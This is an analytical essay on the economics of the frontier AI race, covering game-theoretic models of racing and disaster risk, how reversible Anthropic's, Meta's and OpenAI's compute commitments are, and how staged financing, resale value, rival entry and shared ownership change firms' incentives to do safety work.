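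Each country has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can use the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, a less capable version it understands better, or nothing. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both countries. A country that reaches level 3 can use the technology without danger. A disaster lowers each country's payoff by 1, while losing lowers a country's payoff by a smaller amount that Stafford and colleagues call "enmity".

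In one example, a country at level 2 is ahead of a country at level 1, each has a 25 percent chance of moving up per period, and enmity is 0.3. The outcome depends on the risk of disaster each time a country that hasn't reached level 3 uses its most capable version. Below about 17 percent, both countries use it immediately. Between 17 and 20 percent, the country behind can hold back. Above 20 percent, the leader can hold back too, and if the other country catches up at level 2, both use only the less capable version. These are the safest equilibria for each level of risk, and the countries may fail to reach them.

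A safety improvement can therefore backfire. If it lowers the risk per use from 21 to 16 percent, two countries that would have waited may both go ahead, and the total chance of disaster rises. Large enough improvements still make the race safer. Because the countries in the example were cautious only while the technology was very dangerous, this is a reason to expect less from small safety gains, but not to avoid them.

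An uneven race can also be more dangerous than a close one. When enmity is high and the country behind is fairly capable, it takes risks because that is its only chance of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the country behind is very weak, it holds back unless it catches up. Higher enmity never makes the race safer. Companies should therefore find it easier to wait than hostile countries do, unless falling behind would bankrupt them.

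### Which assumptions matter most

The assumption most likely to fail is that both firms know the hazard rate and agree on it. AI developers disagree widely about how dangerous their work is. In the contest example from *Racing to Ruin*, suppose one firm stops at the ceiling of 3.5, but the other believes the hazard rate is half as high and continues to about 4.4. If the cautious firm is right, the chance of disaster rises from 78 to 91 percent. Disagreement about the danger also damages trust, because a sincere optimist would look to its rival much like the type that never stops.

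The case for waiting also depends heavily on whether the danger ends when development does. A company may stop training new models while its existing ones remain open to theft or misuse. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the danger persists, a firm should compare its profit growth with the added danger from going further, since stopping would not remove the existing danger. In the contest example, with an interest rate of 10 percent, this added danger never justifies giving up more than 0.4 of profit growth. A firm that is level with its rival can gain 0.8 by advancing, so there is no longer any ceiling. The September model offers a way out because safety research gradually removes the danger, but only if that research keeps progressing.

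The assumption that there are only two similar firms matters more for trust than for the ceiling, since each extra rival is one more that might not stop. The assumption that stopping is irreversible is probably the least important. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their ceiling no longer applies if firms can resume, but the threat of resuming can also lead both firms to stop earlier. In the September model, firms that can resume at any time still sometimes keep pace with safety.

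The lack of learning in *Racing to Ruin* is more serious. Like Tan's model, the paper leaves out what both sides could gain from safety research during a pause. But if each firm learned mainly from its own private tests, one might find good evidence that it was safe to continue, and its rival couldn't easily tell whether it was acting on that evidence or cheating.

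## How much of the spending can be undone

The case for investing in stages assumes that a company will stop if the news is bad. Adner and Levinthal questioned this in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004). In their view, an option needs a real right to decide later, a limited loss and a point at which the company would stop if results were poor. They doubted that exploratory projects often have such a point. A project that misses its original goal might still work with a different method or for different customers, so its managers can nearly always find a reason to continue.

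This objection applies to AI research. When a new model disappoints, its developers can change the data or the training method and try again, and no single result proves that the next attempt will fail. In the earlier pilot example, where the project costs 100 and is worth either 180 or 60, the plan is worth 30 if the company always stops after bad news, 25 if it stops half the time and 20 if it never stops.

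The usual reply is that partial flexibility still has value. Suppose the company commits the full 100 but can sell what it has built. In the bad case the asset is worth 60, so selling helps only if a buyer offers more than that. An offer of 80 would raise the value of committing from 20 to 30. Most investments are partly reversible, and a frontier AI company holds several kinds that differ greatly in how it can exit them.

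### Chips, buildings and power

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the cost of a 200-megawatt training campus at about $8.2 billion: about $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. The equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost and loses value fastest. If it loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, it will be worth almost $2.5 billion less after two years, even if other companies still want to buy it.

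Lenders have begun to treat chips a little like aircraft, which airlines have leased for decades. In a March draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh called the analogy imperfect, because AI hardware has a shorter economic life and its value depends on how model designs change. A leasing company that takes back a plane can usually find another airline to fly it, but it may find nobody willing to pay for the electricity to run four-year-old chips.

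The owner can use the chips for something else instead of selling them. How much that is worth depends on why the chips are idle. If one research project has failed, customers may want the capacity, but if demand for AI has fallen everywhere, the chips will earn little in any use and sell for little.

Some owners have passed this risk to the manufacturer. CoreWeave rents out computing power, and in September 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy its unsold capacity through early 2032, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The deal gives CoreWeave something close to a put option, a right to sell at an agreed price. Nvidia will lose money on the deal if demand for its chips falls, which would also hurt its ordinary sales.

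Buildings and power connections last longer and are harder to replace. Securing grid capacity and permits can take several years, so a site that already has them should keep much of its value as long as somebody wants to run AI there. It is worth much less for any other use. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a rack of ordinary servers often used 5 to 10 kilowatts, while current AI racks can draw well over 100 and increasingly need liquid cooling. An owner who switched to ordinary storage would have paid for power and cooling that the new tenant didn't need. Companies can train models far from any city, but many real-time services need to be near their users, so a remote training campus may be a poor place to serve customers.

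### Leases with an exit

Meta's Hyperion data center is an example of a company paying for the option to leave a project. According to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, Meta sold 80 percent of the project's equity to the investment firm Blue Owl for $2.5 billion, and their joint venture borrowed $27.3 billion. Meta, which will be the tenant, signed five four-year leases instead of one 20-year lease and can decline to renew at the end of each. A generation of chips also lasts roughly four years, so Meta will decide whether to renew around the time it would have to buy new chips anyway.

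Meta would have paid 1.2 percentage points less interest if it had borrowed in its own name, according to a rough Princeton estimate. That is about $330 million a year on $27.3 billion. Part of the extra interest pays for the flexibility to exit, and part for keeping the debt off Meta's accounts.

Meta has also guaranteed the landlord a minimum value for the site if Meta leaves. This makes the option to leave worth least when demand for AI has collapsed, which is when Meta is most likely to want it. Suppose the guarantee is 70. If Meta leaves because its own plans have changed, while other companies are still short of capacity, the site might sell for 90 and Meta would owe nothing. If demand has collapsed, the site might sell for 30 and Meta would owe 40.

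Accounting rules let Meta leave both the later leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet, even though it is certain to have to pay for one or the other. The balance sheet therefore makes Meta look freer to back out of its spending than it is.

### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's share filing gives the most detailed public account of a frontier developer's contracts. The November 2 version listed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

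The terms vary a lot by supplier. The table below combines the minimums in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, with the SpaceX terms in Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
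| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimums in their contracts whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. The Microsoft contract is slightly looser, since Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that has not arrived. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was running late, so this right might matter.

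The SpaceX deal is much closer to an option. At full capacity, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month. If it gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion between December 2026 and the end of June 2027, and would avoid most of the $120.5 billion. But SpaceX has an option too, because it can leave on the same terms. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, based on the deal's size in the second quarter.

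Equipment leases are at the other extreme. In September, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, a Reuters report published by KSL, put Anthropic's Broadcom-related leases at about $161.2 billion and said that neither side could cancel them except in a default. Anthropic does have an option to delay some of the payments, at a high price. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement that lets Anthropic cover up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes, or promises to pay later. Broadcom charges 9 percent annual interest and adds it to the debt every quarter, so $100 of rent becomes $131 of debt after three years.

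Most of the flexible spending in the filing falls due in later years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total, about 24 percent, comes from agreements that someone has a right to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Of the $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, only about $4.3 billion, or 6 percent, is of this kind. That probably understates Anthropic's flexibility, because the SpaceX payments alone would be about $37 billion over a year at the full rate, and the $4.3 billion can't include much of that. Even so, a company that became worried about its models now could change its spending for 2030 much more easily than its spending for 2027.

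AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts, most of them with no disclosed cancellation terms. Anthropic may look more tightly bound than OpenAI only because it has had to publish its terms.

### The price of staying flexible

Renting computing capacity for short periods leaves Anthropic more freedom than signing long contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, about half its computing and infrastructure bill for the quarter. According to the filing, this capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under contracts of several years.

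Suppose a unit of capacity costs 100 under a long contract and 130 at short notice. A developer that signs the long contract pays 100 whether or not it needs the capacity. One that waits pays 130 if it needs the capacity and nothing if it doesn't, so waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is below 77 percent. A developer should sign the long contract if it is nearly sure of its demand or fears there will be no capacity left to rent. The extra 30 is the price of the option, and a developer that always refuses to pay it will have few ways to cut its spending later.

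Anthropic is also trying to make its income as fixed as its costs. Kahn reports that it has been moving business customers into multi-year contracts, with minimum payments they can't cancel, in return for lower prices. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, equal to about 15 percent of its obligations for the 12 months after September. The rest of what it owed has to come from customers who are free to leave, from cash or from investors.

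### Buying capacity before the revenue arrives

In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why the company wasn't buying far more computing capacity if it expected very powerful AI within a few years. Amodei answered that he was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would bring in money. Building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, so a developer has to guess its revenue that far ahead.

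Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could have ordered $1 trillion a year of capacity to match, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue came in at even $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". With fivefold growth, revenue would have been only $250 billion. He said that Anthropic had instead bought enough capacity to do well in fairly optimistic cases without betting on continued tenfold growth.

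Amodei also gave a simplified model in which a developer pays $100 billion a year for capacity and plans to use half for research and half for customers, who pay $150 billion. That leaves a profit of $50 billion. If customers want a third less than expected, revenue falls to $100 billion, which eliminates the profit, and research gets two-thirds of the capacity instead of half. If customers want more, the company earns more and research gets a smaller share. In Amodei's words, "you decide the amount of compute first", and demand then determines how it is split between research and customers.

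In this model, a developer can always use spare capacity to train stronger models. That makes buying too much less costly, though perhaps not by much, because Amodei expects diminishing returns once a company spends tens of billions of dollars a year on research. Weak demand also doesn't by itself slow research, since a developer with too much capacity can use the excess to build its next model, until it runs out of money.

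The results since then fit the first half of his account better than the second. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, so demand did grow extremely fast, and Anthropic seems to have ordered too little capacity. According to the model, underestimating demand should have led to a large profit and a shortage of capacity for research. Instead, Anthropic bought more capacity at high short-term prices and reported an operating loss of $567 million. The loss also included $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made a modest profit.

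Radar Digital reports that about $447.5 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due by the end of 2030. After the first 12 months, these payments average about $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times the current pace of revenue. If revenue stopped growing, the payments would exceed it by about $48 billion a year, before salaries. The $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments that Sean reports would cover that gap for less than three years. The real gap would be smaller because some of the agreements can end early. Anthropic therefore needs substantial growth to pay its bills, though not tenfold growth, and it will owe most of the money before it can see whether that growth comes.

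### Staff and training runs

A company can cut its staff within weeks or months, so salaries are among the most reversible of its large costs. But it can't easily recover what those people know, especially if they go to a rival, so it may not be able to rebuild a research team it has shrunk. Anthropic has tried to discourage employees from joining rivals. Rijo describes a class of employee voting stock that disappears if its holder goes to work for a competitor.

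A company can stop a training run on any day and keep the partly trained model. Stopping frees the chips for other work but saves very little cash, because the company usually still has to pay for them.

A commitment to pay for capacity also makes it easier to justify starting a run. Suppose a run's capacity and other resources cost 100 in total, and the company already owes 90 of that under contract. Before it signed the contract, the run had to be worth at least 100. Afterward, the run has to be worth only 10 if there is no other use for the chips, or 80 if customers would pay 70 for the same capacity. This is the correct way to treat money that a company can't get back, so it can happen without any manager being irrational. Adner and Levinthal worried that companies would fail to stop when they should, but a frontier developer with a large enough compute commitment may find that it should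 continue by the ordinary NPV test.

### Funding tied to milestones

Suppliers and investors have been more careful than developers to keep their options open. Zinner describes an agreement in which Google may provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more through December 2030, on conditions that include revenue targets. Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses those targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

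These are textbook staged investments, but the investor holds the option. If Anthropic's revenue fell, it would still owe Google the minimum payments, while Google could withhold its funding when Anthropic needed it most. Amazon's milestones depend on capacity instead of revenue, so they give Anthropic a reason to keep taking capacity even if it has begun to doubt the need for it.

OpenAI's deals with chipmakers have a similar form. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The companies planned the first gigawatt for the second half of 2026. OpenAI would lose the remaining shares if it stopped early, so it has a reason to continue. Reuters reports that AMD has since committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's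 stock and to supply Anthropic with capacity that the companies expect to exceed $20 billion.

Nvidia kept more freedom to change its plans. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt of Nvidia systems came into use. The letter of intent did not bind either side, and in early 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead.

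### Where the risk goes

According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the largest cloud companies' capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, so they increasingly rely on outside money. Different companies now often use the computers, own the buildings and lend the money. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that such arrangements "transform rather than eliminate risk". Outside lenders may fund 70 to 80 percent of a building and its power supply, far more than the cloud companies' own accounts suggest.

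Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces who would bear the loss in one of Anthropic's deals. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. The lenders pay out in about 16 installments as the equipment arrives, so they never have much more at risk than the equipment already delivered.

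If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Senior lenders, who are owed $30 billion, get the proceeds first, and Broadcom covers any shortfall up to about $29 billion. Junior lenders, who are owed $4.5 billion, have no such protection. The following amounts, in billions of dollars, assume Anthropic defaults while it still owes all of the money.

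| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 29 | 1 | 4.5 |

Most of the senior debt, which has Broadcom's promise, pays 5.75 percent interest, while the junior debt, which does not, pays 8.5 percent. The 2.75-point gap reflects both the promise and the senior lenders' right to be repaid first, so it is an upper bound on what the promise is worth to them. On the $24 billion of senior debt that pays 5.75 percent, the gap comes to $660 million a year.

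Epoch AI found a similar arrangement at five data centers being built for Anthropic, with about $15.2 billion of debt. Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's initial building lease lasts ten years, with two options to extend it by five, but the chip lease lasts only five. If Anthropic doesn't want new chips when the chip lease ends, someone still has to pay for the building.

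Spreading a loss among several companies helps if each can bear its share, and Broadcom and Google are much more established than Anthropic. It helps less if the same event hurts them all. AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing, 89 percent of it from OpenAI and Anthropic. Oracle's share is about $300 billion, all from OpenAI. A fall in demand for AI would hurt the tenants, lower the value of the chips that secure the loans, and reduce the income of the suppliers that guaranteed them.

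A developer can also get out of its commitments by going bankrupt. Its shareholders can't lose more than they put in, so in a narrow sense their loss is limited, as Adner and Levinthal require. Suppliers and lenders bear the rest. That may make the developer's owners more willing to gamble, although bankruptcy is a poor option for anyone who wants the company to survive.

### When lenders hold back

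All of this depends on lenders continuing to fund construction. The BIS, an international organization owned by central banks, reported that the cost of insuring cloud companies' debt against default had risen, especially for companies with lower credit ratings. Most of the new borrowing was for more than five years, which protects projects that are already funded. PREA Quarterly (2026), a magazine for property investors, reported that by summer 2026 a new kind of bond sale had also eased fears about a large amount of debt coming due at once. The magazine still warned that chips were losing value faster than their leases were running out, and that some projects' income did not cover their debt payments.

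Tighter credit would affect new projects first. Anthropic warns in its filing that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and build sites, and that without it the capacity may arrive late or not at all. Many of the conditional commitments, which total $213.8 billion, depend on suppliers finding that money. If lenders held back, Anthropic would avoid part of its future bill and lose the capacity that went with it, but the lenders would have made that decision.

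A company that raises money by selling shares avoids some of this pressure because it has no loan to repay. Radar Digital reported in late October that Meta was seeking to raise up to $95 billion this way. Shareholders can still refuse to buy in the next share sale, but they can't demand their money back if the company decides to wait.

### Options and obligations

Most frontier spending is harder to undo than the word "staged" suggests, though the layers differ a great deal.

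| Spending | Earliest way out | Behaves more like |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Any day, though payments for the chips continue | An option on how to use capacity |
| Staff | Weeks or months | An option, but a costly one to reverse |
| Capacity rented at short notice | End of a short contract | An option, at a higher price |
| Anthropic's SpaceX capacity | 90 days after notice, from early 2027 | An option that both sides hold |
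| Meta's Hyperion leases | Every four years, with a guarantee to honor | Part option, part obligation |
| Anthropic's debt-financed chips | End of a five-year lease | An obligation |
| Anthropic's cloud minimums | 2033 to 2036 | An obligation |
| Chips a company owns | A sale, at a price that falls quickly | Money mostly spent |
| Buildings and power a company owns | A sale, mainly to other AI companies | Money partly recoverable |

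The decisions a developer can reverse quickly are mostly about how it uses its computers. It can pause a model tomorrow, but it has committed to years of payments for the computers and can't reverse that. It has the most freedom to hold back spending before it signs for capacity. Amodei puts signing a year or two before the capacity is ready, which is well before anyone can test the models that will run on it.

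## Whether staged and hedged bets ease or add to the pressure on safety work

Flexible financing can ease or add to the pressure on safety work. A company that can exit its investments cheaply has less to lose if a competitor wins the race, so it should be more willing to slow down for safety. But cheap exits also attract competitors, and some arrangements that protect a company's owners when it loses the race also protect them when it causes an accident.

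### The price of one safety step

Suppose several companies are competing for a prize worth 100, and the losers get nothing. One of them is considering an extra round of safety work before it releases a model. The delay would lower its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which would cost it 10 on average. The work would also lower the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. An accident would cost the company 400 and society as a whole 2,000, so the work would save them 8 and 40 on average. The company skips the work because the 8 it would save is less than the 10 it would lose from the delay.

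The trade-off is a familiar one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer which delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. In general, a company that cares only about its own money will take the step if

c × (W − L) < a × D

Here c is how much of its chance of winning the firm gives up, W is what winning is worth, L is what the firm has left if it loses, a is the reduction in the chance of an accident, and D is the firm's own loss from an accident. Financing affects L and D directly, and it affects c by influencing the number of rivals.

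| Case | Cost of the step | Saving to the company | Does it take the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losers get nothing | 10 | 8 | No |
| A loser can resell its equipment for 30 | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| Losing bankrupts the company and destroys 60 of existing value | 16 | 8 | No |
| A loser can resell for 30, but extra rivals raise the chance lost to 15 points | 10.5 | 8 | No |

Taking the step lowers the company's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Resale value makes that loss smaller, because winning is then worth 70 more than losing instead of 100. Bankruptcy makes it larger, because the gap grows to 160. In the last case, the resale value also attracts competitors, so the step is once again not worthwhile for the company. Society would want the step in all four cases, because the chance of winning that one company gives up goes to another.

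### Tests that can change the decision

Staging gives a company chances to act on what it has learned. For example, suppose one model in four has a hidden flaw that makes an accident 8 percentage points more likely unless the company does the extra work. Doing that work on every model still reduces the chance of an accident by an average of 2 points. If a quick test can reveal the flaw, the company needs to do the work on only a quarter of its models. The work then costs an average of 2.5 per model and still saves an average of 8, so the company should be willing to pay up to 5.5 per model for the test.

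Once the test has found a flaw, fixing it saves the company 32. The company would then fix the flaw even if losing the race would bankrupt it, because the fix costs only 16. A good test can therefore overcome much stronger financial pressure than a moderate resale value can, but only if the company can still delay the release.

The test also has to be accurate. If it misses half of the flawed models, the company is still better off using it, but it will skip the extra work after every clean result. The flawed models that the test missed will then be released unrepaired, and society will get only half the benefit.

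Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can distort the timing of AI deployment. Firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, which is more likely when their technologies are similar, or they may hold back to learn from a rival's experience. A firm that loses little by waiting has more reason to hold back. That may be safer for the firm, but it leaves the testing to whichever rival is least patient.

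Flexibility matters less for the safety budget itself. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks what a regulator loses by fixing the shares of computing capacity for research, safety and customers before it knows how productive safety research will be. Gan tries 13 versions of the technology. In the ten where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, a rule fixed in advance raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points, compared with the best constant rule for that version. In the three where it does, the increase can reach 5.9 points. A company could therefore promise a share of its capacity to safety early on without giving up much, as long as it can tell safety research from capability research.

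### Capacity that can move between uses

A developer that moves chips from serving customers to safety work doesn't have to delay its next model. In the example, its chance of winning would not fall, and it would take the step as long as the lost sales came to less than 8.

In Gan's 18-month scenario, a company that puts early safety research ahead of customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. It starts with more than a third of its capacity on safety and cuts back later. Raising safety's share from 5 to about 15 percent for the whole period causes the same two-month loss of customer service but lowers the chance only to 58 percent.

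Whether customers are the right source of chips depends on how much of the capacity freed by capability research they can use. That research stops at the end of the 18 months, freeing half the company's capacity. If customers can use all of it, they benefit from the research finishing on time. Taking chips from customers then removes 0.084 of cumulative hazard per unit of service they lose, compared with 0.062 for taking chips from research. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, the figure for research rises to 0.111, so research should give up capacity too.

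Anthropic's accounts point toward taking the computing capacity from research. Gan calculates from the company's share filing that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though that figure includes free users and internal use as well as research. In the model, research is the cheaper source once it takes more than 64 percent of capacity, whatever customers can use later. But it is also the source that slows the company down. The delay may be short. In the baseline scenario, where research has half the capacity, the best rules with a two-month loss of service postpone any level of capability by at most about 1.2 months.

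These results apply to a regulator that controls one company and considers service to customers but not money. A developer with large bills has a reason to protect the capacity it uses for both customers and research, because customers provide the cash to pay this year's suppliers and research is supposed to provide it later. Reusable capacity makes it easier to fit in safety work, but the developer still has to be willing to give something up.

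### Bills, milestones and limited losses

Fixed payments make delay more expensive because the company owes them even when it pauses. In the case where a loser can resell its equipment for 30 and the safety step costs 7, the cost rises to 9 if the step idles some capacity for which the company still owes 2. The company then skips the step. A company that rented by the month could return the idle capacity. A company with fixed payments that could sell the idle time for 1.50 would face a total cost of only 7.50 and would still take the step.

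Funding milestones can have the same effect. Suppose an investor has promised funding worth 20 to the company if it reaches a capability target by a certain date, and the safety step lowers the chance of meeting that date by 10 percentage points. This adds 2 to the step's expected cost, which is again enough for the company to skip it. A revenue target has much the same effect if most of the revenue will come from the new model. If the investor also required the model to pass a demanding safety test, the safety step could instead make the payment more likely.

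Limited losses weaken a company's incentive to take the safety step. The example assumes that an accident would cost the company 400, but a company worth 200 can't lose more than 200. The safety step then saves it only 4, so it will skip the step even with the resale value. Investors who commit money in stages have even less at stake. Someone who has put 20 into a pilot loses 20 whether the pilot simply fails or causes an accident that costs other people 2,000.

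A start-up that is short of money may face pressure both to survive and to win. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the owners and managers of AI start-ups probably feel both, despite their companies' high valuations. It also points out that safety research competes with other research for funding. A failing company gains a lot from finishing first and can push most of the cost of an accident onto others, so it has little financial reason to do safety work.

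### More money and more rivals

Cheap, flexible funding can give existing developers more to spend or allow new ones to enter. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that these two changes have different effects. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI.

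If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the danger rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to each firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, much like Tan's, is that staying out of the race would not protect a firm from a disaster (quoted by UChicago Harris, 2026, the policy school where two of the three economists work).

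Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises the risk that AGI ends in disaster when the number of firms is above the critical number, but lowers that risk when there are fewer, because firms can then use the extra money to make their systems safer. An investment boom is therefore most worrying when it pays for new competitors. If the same money went to a small number of established developers, it might relieve some of the pressure on their safety budgets.

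*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts illustrative numbers on a similar race, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its capacity to devote to capability research, while safety work stays at 5 percent. A catastrophe caused by any company wipes out all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, every company keeps some value, B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π. A company that finishes a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize.

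| Case | Capacity spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| Four or five companies | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies, prize one-third as large | 8.4% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three companies, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

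Gan chose the 50 percent and 75 percent as starting assumptions, so only the differences between the cases are results. The main reason for them is the amount of danger a company will accept to save a month. It will delay for another month only if that lowers cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × Π / (Π + N × B)

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent and κ is 0.075, which measures how strongly an early finish improves a company's odds. With three companies and a prize three times as large as B, the threshold is about 8.3 percent. A rule that bound all three companies would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

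The threshold rises with the number of companies, but for a different reason than in the safety-step example. If the companies are evenly matched, a month's delay lowers each one's chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points when there are two companies and 1.4 when there are four, so delay matters less to each as the number grows. But each company also expects to own less of the industry, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe. The formula also assumes that each company causes an equal share of a fixed total danger, so each one's speed affects the danger less when there are more companies.

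If each new company instead adds its own danger, Gan finds that each may slow down as the number of companies grows. Total risk still rises in the cases tested, which range from one company to five.

In this model, a larger cushion for the losers lowers the risk substantially. If the prize equals what each company keeps whether or not it wins, instead of being three times as large, the threshold for three companies falls from 8.3 to 4.5 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Under the model's formula, it would take nine companies to bring the threshold back to 8.3 percent, and at least seven to bring the total risk back to 75 percent if each newcomer adds its own danger. This suggests that a good cushion could outweigh the effect of one or two new competitors.

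A company that expects to keep a valuable business even if it loses the race has more reason to avoid a disaster that would end every AI business. It would not have this extra reason for caution if its owners had already taken their money out of the business or could keep it after a disaster.

The benefit may also be smaller if AI is less dangerous. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the prize accounts for an average of 44 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 65 percent in the baseline. The rest comes from companies ignoring the danger they pose to each other, which a cushion does little to correct.

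A company that slows down alone achieves much less. If one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under a rule that binds everyone. A larger cushion could make slight slowdowns even less effective. With three companies and a prize less than three times as large as B, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives more reason for hope, because rivals slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution.

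### Investors with stakes in several rivals

An investor who owns shares in two competing developers cares less about which one wins. Suppose the company in the original example has a single rival, which gains whatever chance of winning the company gives up by taking the safety step. If the investor owns the same fraction of both, it loses nothing overall from the step, which still lowers the risk of an accident. The investor would want the company to take the step even if its stake in the rival were only a little over a fifth as large as its stake in the company.

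Shared ownership in effect lowers the enmity between rivals that Stafford and colleagues modelled. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, perhaps because a disaster would damage the economy the firm depends on. Investors with holdings throughout the economy have even more reason for this preference, since they would bear part of the 2,000 that an accident costs society.

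An investor that also sells to the developers, as Google, Amazon and Nvidia do, may instead prefer that a company skip a safety step. Suppose the investor owns a tenth of each company. The step saves the investor 0.80, but if the delay also costs it 1 in profit on chips, it would rather the company go ahead without the step. If the accident would cost the rival 400 too, the step would save the investor 1.60, and it would support the step.

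Hedging can also create the race that the investor later wants to slow. A fund that can't tell which of two developers will win might back a third to protect itself against picking the wrong one. In Gan's numbers, going from two companies to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. The fund might later push all three toward caution, but only if it has enough influence over each, which small shareholders usually lack.

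Shared ownership is most likely to help when the investor holds large stakes in companies that would exist anyway and makes little from selling to them. The current supplier-investors don't fit that description very well.

### Which effect is larger

In the safety-step example, a resale value of 30 lowers the cost of caution unless it attracts enough rivals to raise the chance lost from 10 points to more than about 14.3. The company takes the step only if the chance lost stays below about 11.4 points, which leaves little room for new competitors. The race model leaves much more room because a cushion gives each company more to lose in a catastrophe, as well as making it less painful to lose the race.

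New entry is probably the smaller problem at the frontier, at least for now. A training campus can cost more than $8 billion, and being able to recover some of the equipment cost won't attract many serious competitors. Entry may matter more among smaller developers that can rent their capacity.

The larger problem is that many of the hedges protect someone other than the developer. Anthropic's investors can withhold later funding and its lenders have a guarantor, but Anthropic owes its minimum cloud payments whether it wins or loses. Such hedges make a race easier to finance but don't reduce the developer's losses if it comes second.

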